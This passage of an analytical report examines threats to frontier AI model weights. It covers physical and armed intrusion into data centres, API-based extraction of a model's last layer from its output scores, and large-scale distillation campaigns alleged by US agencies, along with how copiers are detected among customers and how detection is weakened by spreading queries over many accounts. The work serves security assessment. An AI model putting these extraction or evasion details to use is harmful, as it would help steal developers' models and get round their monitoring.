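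OC5 attackers score 5 for evading such controls, partly because one visit may be enough. RAND warns that an intruder can turn brief access to a machine into lasting remote control. The state may also face little risk, because it can anonymously hire local criminals if a site is easy to enter. Almost 12% of the more than 20,000 US data breaches in RAND's source involved some physical element, though most were surely unlike state operations.

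The intruder can also choose a place that is easier to enter than the data centre, such as an employee's home or hotel room. RAND cites news reports that someone was believed to have copied the laptop of Carlos Gutierrez, then the US commerce secretary, during a trip to China in 2007. Constantin lists a listening device in an OpenAI meeting room among the incidents that have drawn Silicon Valley's attention to espionage. If a company keeps its weights off laptops and out of its offices, an intruder in these places could steal passwords or ideas, but not the weights themselves.

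The score of 5 is believable for the average company that RAND's experts had in mind, but much less so for a site with SL5's supervised access and regular inspections.

### Entering by force

In an armed break-in, trained agents may drug the guards or use violence. RAND cites a data centre in Chicago where robbers overpowered a guard and stole server equipment, the fourth break-in there in two years. It still gives crime syndicates a score of only 1 for this kind of attack, probably because a stolen server helps a weight thief only if it gives access to something useful, and the disks in a well-run data centre are encrypted. The company also knows at once that someone has broken in, whereas after a covert visit it may suspect nothing.

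The main deterrent for a state is the risk of getting caught. Police may arrest the agents, and RAND notes that investigators can trace people with such training and equipment more easily than hired burglars. A standard operation would rarely justify risking a diplomatic crisis, which fits the score of 2 for such operations. The score of 4 for OC5 means the experts thought a top state would probably accept that risk if it badly wanted the weights and had no easier way to get them.

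Military takeover scores only 2 for OC5 because of the enormous cost and likely retaliation. RAND says capable states have people trained for much harder targets. During Myanmar's 2021 coup, soldiers broke into data centres across the country and held resisting employees at gunpoint, but they were acting in their own country and didn't have to fear a foreign army's response.

That deterrent would be weaker in a war, because a country that is already fighting has much less to lose by seizing its enemy's data centre. RAND points to the nuclear power plant in Ukraine that Russian forces attacked and seized after the invasion had begun. An attack would also be less dangerous for the attacker if the site were in a small country without strong allies rather than in the United States.

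Soldiers can capture a building more easily than they can get a working model out of it. If the machines erase their encryption keys when someone forces a door, the attackers may be left with disks they can't read. The guards then only have to hold out until the keys are gone, as long as the system also clears the unencrypted weights from the running chips.

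## Copying a model through its answers

The methods described so far all require access to a company's machines, suppliers or staff. But anyone who pays for a model's answers may be able to use them to copy the model without breaking in. In model extraction, the attacker works out the model's weights from its answers, whereas distillation only produces a different model that imitates the original.

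The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about extraction, with opinions ranging from "very easy" to "obviously infeasible". RAND gave both methods a 3 for a top-priority state operation (OC5), though most of the experts admitted they didn't know how well AI-specific attacks work. Since then, researchers have made slow progress on extraction, while companies have used distillation on a huge scale.

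### How the scores gave away the last layer

A language model condenses the conversation so far into a list of a few thousand numbers. The length of this list is the model's width. The last layer of weights turns the list into a score for each token in the vocabulary, which may have 100,000 entries. The higher the score, the more likely the model is to choose that token next.

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, exploited the fact that so many scores come from so few numbers. Take a toy model with a width of two, whose list holds the numbers x and y, and whose four tokens get the scores

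x, y, x + y and 2x − y.

If a model has a width of two, you can build every set of scores it produces by mixing two different sets. If its width is 2,048, you need 2,048 sets. The researchers therefore measured width by collecting the scores for many random prompts and counting how many sets were not mixtures of the others. For the open model Pythia-1.4B, the count stopped growing at 2,048, its true width.

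The same scores partly reveal the weights in the last layer. An outsider sees only the product W × g, where W is the table of those weights and g is the list of numbers. Many different pairs of W and g give the same product, so the attack recovers only W multiplied by some unknown square table.

Companies didn't show customers all the scores. OpenAI's interface gave probabilities for only the five likeliest tokens, but it let customers raise the score of any token they chose. The researchers could reconstruct the full set of scores by raising those of different tokens in turn. They tested this on OpenAI's models with the company's permission.

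| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed the widths and asked the researchers not to publish the last two. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) independently found the same leak and estimated the width of gpt-3.5-turbo at about 4,096.

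OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. By late 2025, OpenAI was the only major provider that still gave customers these probabilities, and only for a few models, according to *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025).

### From one layer to a whole model

The last layer is a small part of a large model. In LLaMA 65B, an open model on which Carlini and colleagues also tested the attack, it has 8,192 × 32,000 weights, or about 262 million, which is 0.4% of the model. The unknown square table leaves about a quarter of those weights undetermined. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack to the layers below, and no immediate practical use for the layer they had recovered.

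Recovering the last layer more exactly is much harder. The scores lie on a many-dimensional ellipse whose shape reveals more about the weights, but finding that shape takes far more queries. In a 2025 paper, Finlayson and colleagues estimated the cost at about $150,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo and over $16 million for a model with 70 billion weights at GPT-4 Turbo's prices. For the larger model, the computation would then take thousands of years. That is a rough extrapolation from tiny examples, but computing time grows with the sixth power of the model's width, so doubling the width multiplies the time by 64.

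Researchers have extracted only small networks in full. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2024) describes how nearly a million weights were recovered from an image classifier that revealed only its final label, such as "dog" or "car". *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) showed that part of this attack can become exponentially harder as a network gains layers. The classifier had four hidden layers, and frontier models have many more.

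The strongest result on the design that language models use is only days old. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of a Single Full Transformer Block under Finite Precision*, Zheng, Chen and Dong (2026) recovered a working copy of one transformer block, the unit that language models stack many times. The block had just over a million weights, and the attack took fewer than half a million queries. On new inputs, the copy's output differed from the original's by less than 1%, even in the least precise number format they tested.

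Their attacker had three advantages that no customer of OpenAI or Anthropic has: they knew the block's design, could feed it any numbers instead of words, and saw its raw output. The researchers had also made the block for the experiment, and it ignored word order. A two-terabyte model has about a million times as many weights as the block, and its blocks feed into one another. Zheng and colleagues cite other work from November 2026 that handles several blocks at once, but only in small models and with an attacker who sees even more of the output. They also disclose that AI contributed substantially to their paper, so progress may speed up.

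The amount of information in the weights doesn't rule out extraction. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits, so text answers would need roughly a trillion tokens to convey two terabytes. At an assumed $10 per million tokens, that would cost about $10 million, the most that a standard state operation (OC4) can spend. No published method comes anywhere near 17 bits per token using text alone. An intelligence service might have a better method, but on the public evidence the experts who called extraction infeasible are right about entire frontier models. The experts who called it easy may have been thinking of single layers.

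### Training on another model's answers

In distillation, a developer collects a large set of questions, records a strong model's answers, and trains another model, called the student, to give similar ones. The developer doesn't need to calculate the strong model's weights. The answers are especially useful if they include the reasoning steps, because the student can then learn the method as well as the result.

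Developers openly distil models all the time. The US think tank CNAS (2026) gives the example of Black Forest Labs, which distilled its best image generator into smaller versions, and notes that OpenAI sells tools for distilling its models. It uses the term "adversarial distillation" for large-scale copying through unauthorised access on behalf of a foreign adversary.

On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies of copying models in this way. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), reports a total of billions of tokens in millions of exchanges since at least late 2024.

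| Company | US models it allegedly copied from | What it allegedly improved |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Claude, GPT, Gemini, Grok | R1 and V3 |
| Moonshot AI | Mainly Claude Fable 5 and GPT-4o | Kimi-K3 and Kimi-K2 |
| Alibaba | Claude, GPT-5 | Its Qwen models |
| MiniMax | Claude, Gemini | M2 |
| StepFun | Claude, GPT-5 | Step 4 |
| Z.AI | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 | Step-by-step reasoning |

The companies allegedly reached the models through resellers, shared subscriptions and fraudulent accounts. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that MiniMax switched to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. American developers had already reported similar campaigns. Lawfare writes that in February, Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges with Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and Google described an attack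 that used 100,000 queries to Gemini.

The agencies also claim that distillation is the core of these companies' AI development, not a supplement to it. The amount of text involved doesn't settle whether that's true. Ten billion tokens would be less than 0.1% of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek says it trained V3, so a model must get most of its general knowledge elsewhere. But developers teach skills such as reasoning and coding late in training, with far less text, so a few billion good tokens could improve those skills a lot.

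Some details in the advisory are also wrong or at least careless. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic followed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September, months after the first version of R1 came out. The agencies may have meant later versions. Their list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI gives away. The main accusation still fits the developers' own reports, but these slips are a reason not to rely on the advisory for exactly which company copied which models.

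### What Beijing knew, and its reply

The agencies say the Chinese government "likely" knew about the copying. SecureWorld points out that they present no direct evidence that the state directed it. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* says political leaders tacitly encouraged the practice but did not order it. On this evidence, companies did the copying and the state tolerated it, so the campaigns reveal little about what China's intelligence services can do.

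China rejects the accusations. Its embassy called similar claims in an April 2026 White House memo "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. After the September advisory, China warned of "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese AI models, as Martindale (2026) reports in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*. The six companies don't appear to have answered the advisory in detail.

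It is also unclear whether distillation is legally theft. It often breaks a developer's terms of service, but LawAI, a legal research institute, thinks the campaigns that AI companies have described are very unlikely to support a trade secret claim under current US law. A company that distils a model therefore faces much less legal risk than an engineer who copies confidential files.

### Spotting a copier among the customers

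The three agencies recommend that developers look for suspicious usage, subtly alter the answers they give to suspects, and share what they learn with one another and with cloud providers. Warning signs include new accounts that immediately hit their usage limits and subscriptions that carry as much traffic as a large business.

*An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) treats detection as a matter of monitoring traffic, because each query looks plausible on its own and the evidence builds up only over many of them. Spreading the queries over many accounts weakens that evidence. The campaigns that Anthropic reported averaged about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach. The best argument for sharing information is that a campaign that looks small to each of four developers may look large when they pool their data. But the agencies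 don't say who would organise the sharing among competitors.

A developer can make its answers less useful to a copier by shortening the reasoning or varying the style. The agencies advise against telling the suspect, who would then switch to another account. But honest customers could get worse answers too. Suppose a service has 10 million accounts, 24,000 of them fraudulent, and its detector catches 90% of the fraudulent ones while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It would flag about 21,600 fraudulent accounts and almost 100,000 honest ones. A developer would need much better evidence than a flag from this detector before secretly giving anyone worse answers.

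Developers also hide most of their models' reasoning, partly to make distillation harder. In October 2026 the security firm Xint reported a weakness in this protection. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) reports that a flaw in compaction, which OpenAI's models use to condense long conversations, let researchers move reasoning traces from one model to another. That could make distillation cheaper, though the report isn't evidence that any company had used the flaw. None of these defences helps against someone who buys other customers' recorded conversations. Martindale considers such purchases harder to stop than direct copying.

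### How good the copy is

The most useful public measurements come from DeepSeek. In January 2025 it trained several smaller open models on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1, then tested them against R1. The table gives results for a mathematics contest and for difficult multiple-choice science questions, on which guessing scores 25%.

| Model | Weights | Mathematics (AIME 2024) | Science (GPQA Diamond) |
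|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the original | 671 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, large | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Distilled, medium | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, small | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |

The largest of these three students scored within about ten points of a model twenty times its size. DeepSeek also tried to teach a model the same size as this student to reason by trial and error, without R1's examples, and that model scored only 47% on the mathematics test. Distillation worked much better. But DeepSeek could see all of R1's reasoning and choose the best examples, whereas an outsider copying Claude or GPT usually gets less.

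Students do worse on tasks their examples don't cover. In 2023, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, trained open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged about 70% of the students' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better, but the students had mostly learned its style and had hardly improved on tasks outside their examples. Those students were small and had few examples by today's standards, so the result is more useful for deciding how to test a copy than for predicting how bad it will be.

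A student can beat its teacher at some tasks. *Let Them Steal* (2026) cites a 2022 study in which a copy did so on certain benchmarks. A company that copies from Claude, GPT and Gemini at once can also combine their strengths. Nobody has published a comparable test of a recent frontier model against a competitor's unauthorised copy, so the size of the gap between them is unknown.

### Whether a state would still want the weights

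For a company that wants a competitive product, distillation probably delivers much of what a theft would. The company owns the student model's weights, runs them without the original developer's monitoring, and can repeat the process with each new model. Distillation is also cheap. At an assumed $15 per million tokens, ten billion tokens cost $150,000. The agencies call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it omits the copied data, but at that price the data would add less than 3 percent. The omission is large only if the total includes what American companies spent building the models that produced the answers.

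Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, argues that the abilities of distilled models may not last as defences improve, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). This is a fair point about future models, because a company that depends on copying will fall behind if it loses access, but models that have already been distilled will keep their abilities.

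Distillation is much less useful to a state that wants the most dangerous abilities. A student model learns little from questions that the original model refuses to answer, and no one outside the company can distil a model that it hasn't released. Anthropic and OpenAI used unreleased models to find weaknesses in widely used encryption, so a state that wanted those models' abilities would have to develop them itself or break in.

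If distillation gives a state most of what it wants, the cheapest-path argument suggests that the state will often not bother with a riskier operation. Suppose a model's weights are worth $100 million to a state, and stealing them would cost $50 million, including the risk of getting caught. The theft would be worthwhile if the state had no alternative, but if distillation delivers 70% of the value, the weights add only $30 million and the state would not steal them. If the weights were worth $1 billion, they would still add $300 million, and the state would go ahead. Cheap distillation therefore protects ordinary commercial models from theft better than it protects the models a state wants most.

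Distillation can also give a state another reason to steal weights. Whoever holds the weights can distil from them without having to pay for answers, hide among customers or risk losing access, and can see every score and reasoning step. Anthropic expects that if developers succeed in blocking distillation, some of the demand will shift to theft. A company that tightens its checks on customers should therefore strengthen the protection of its weights at the same time.
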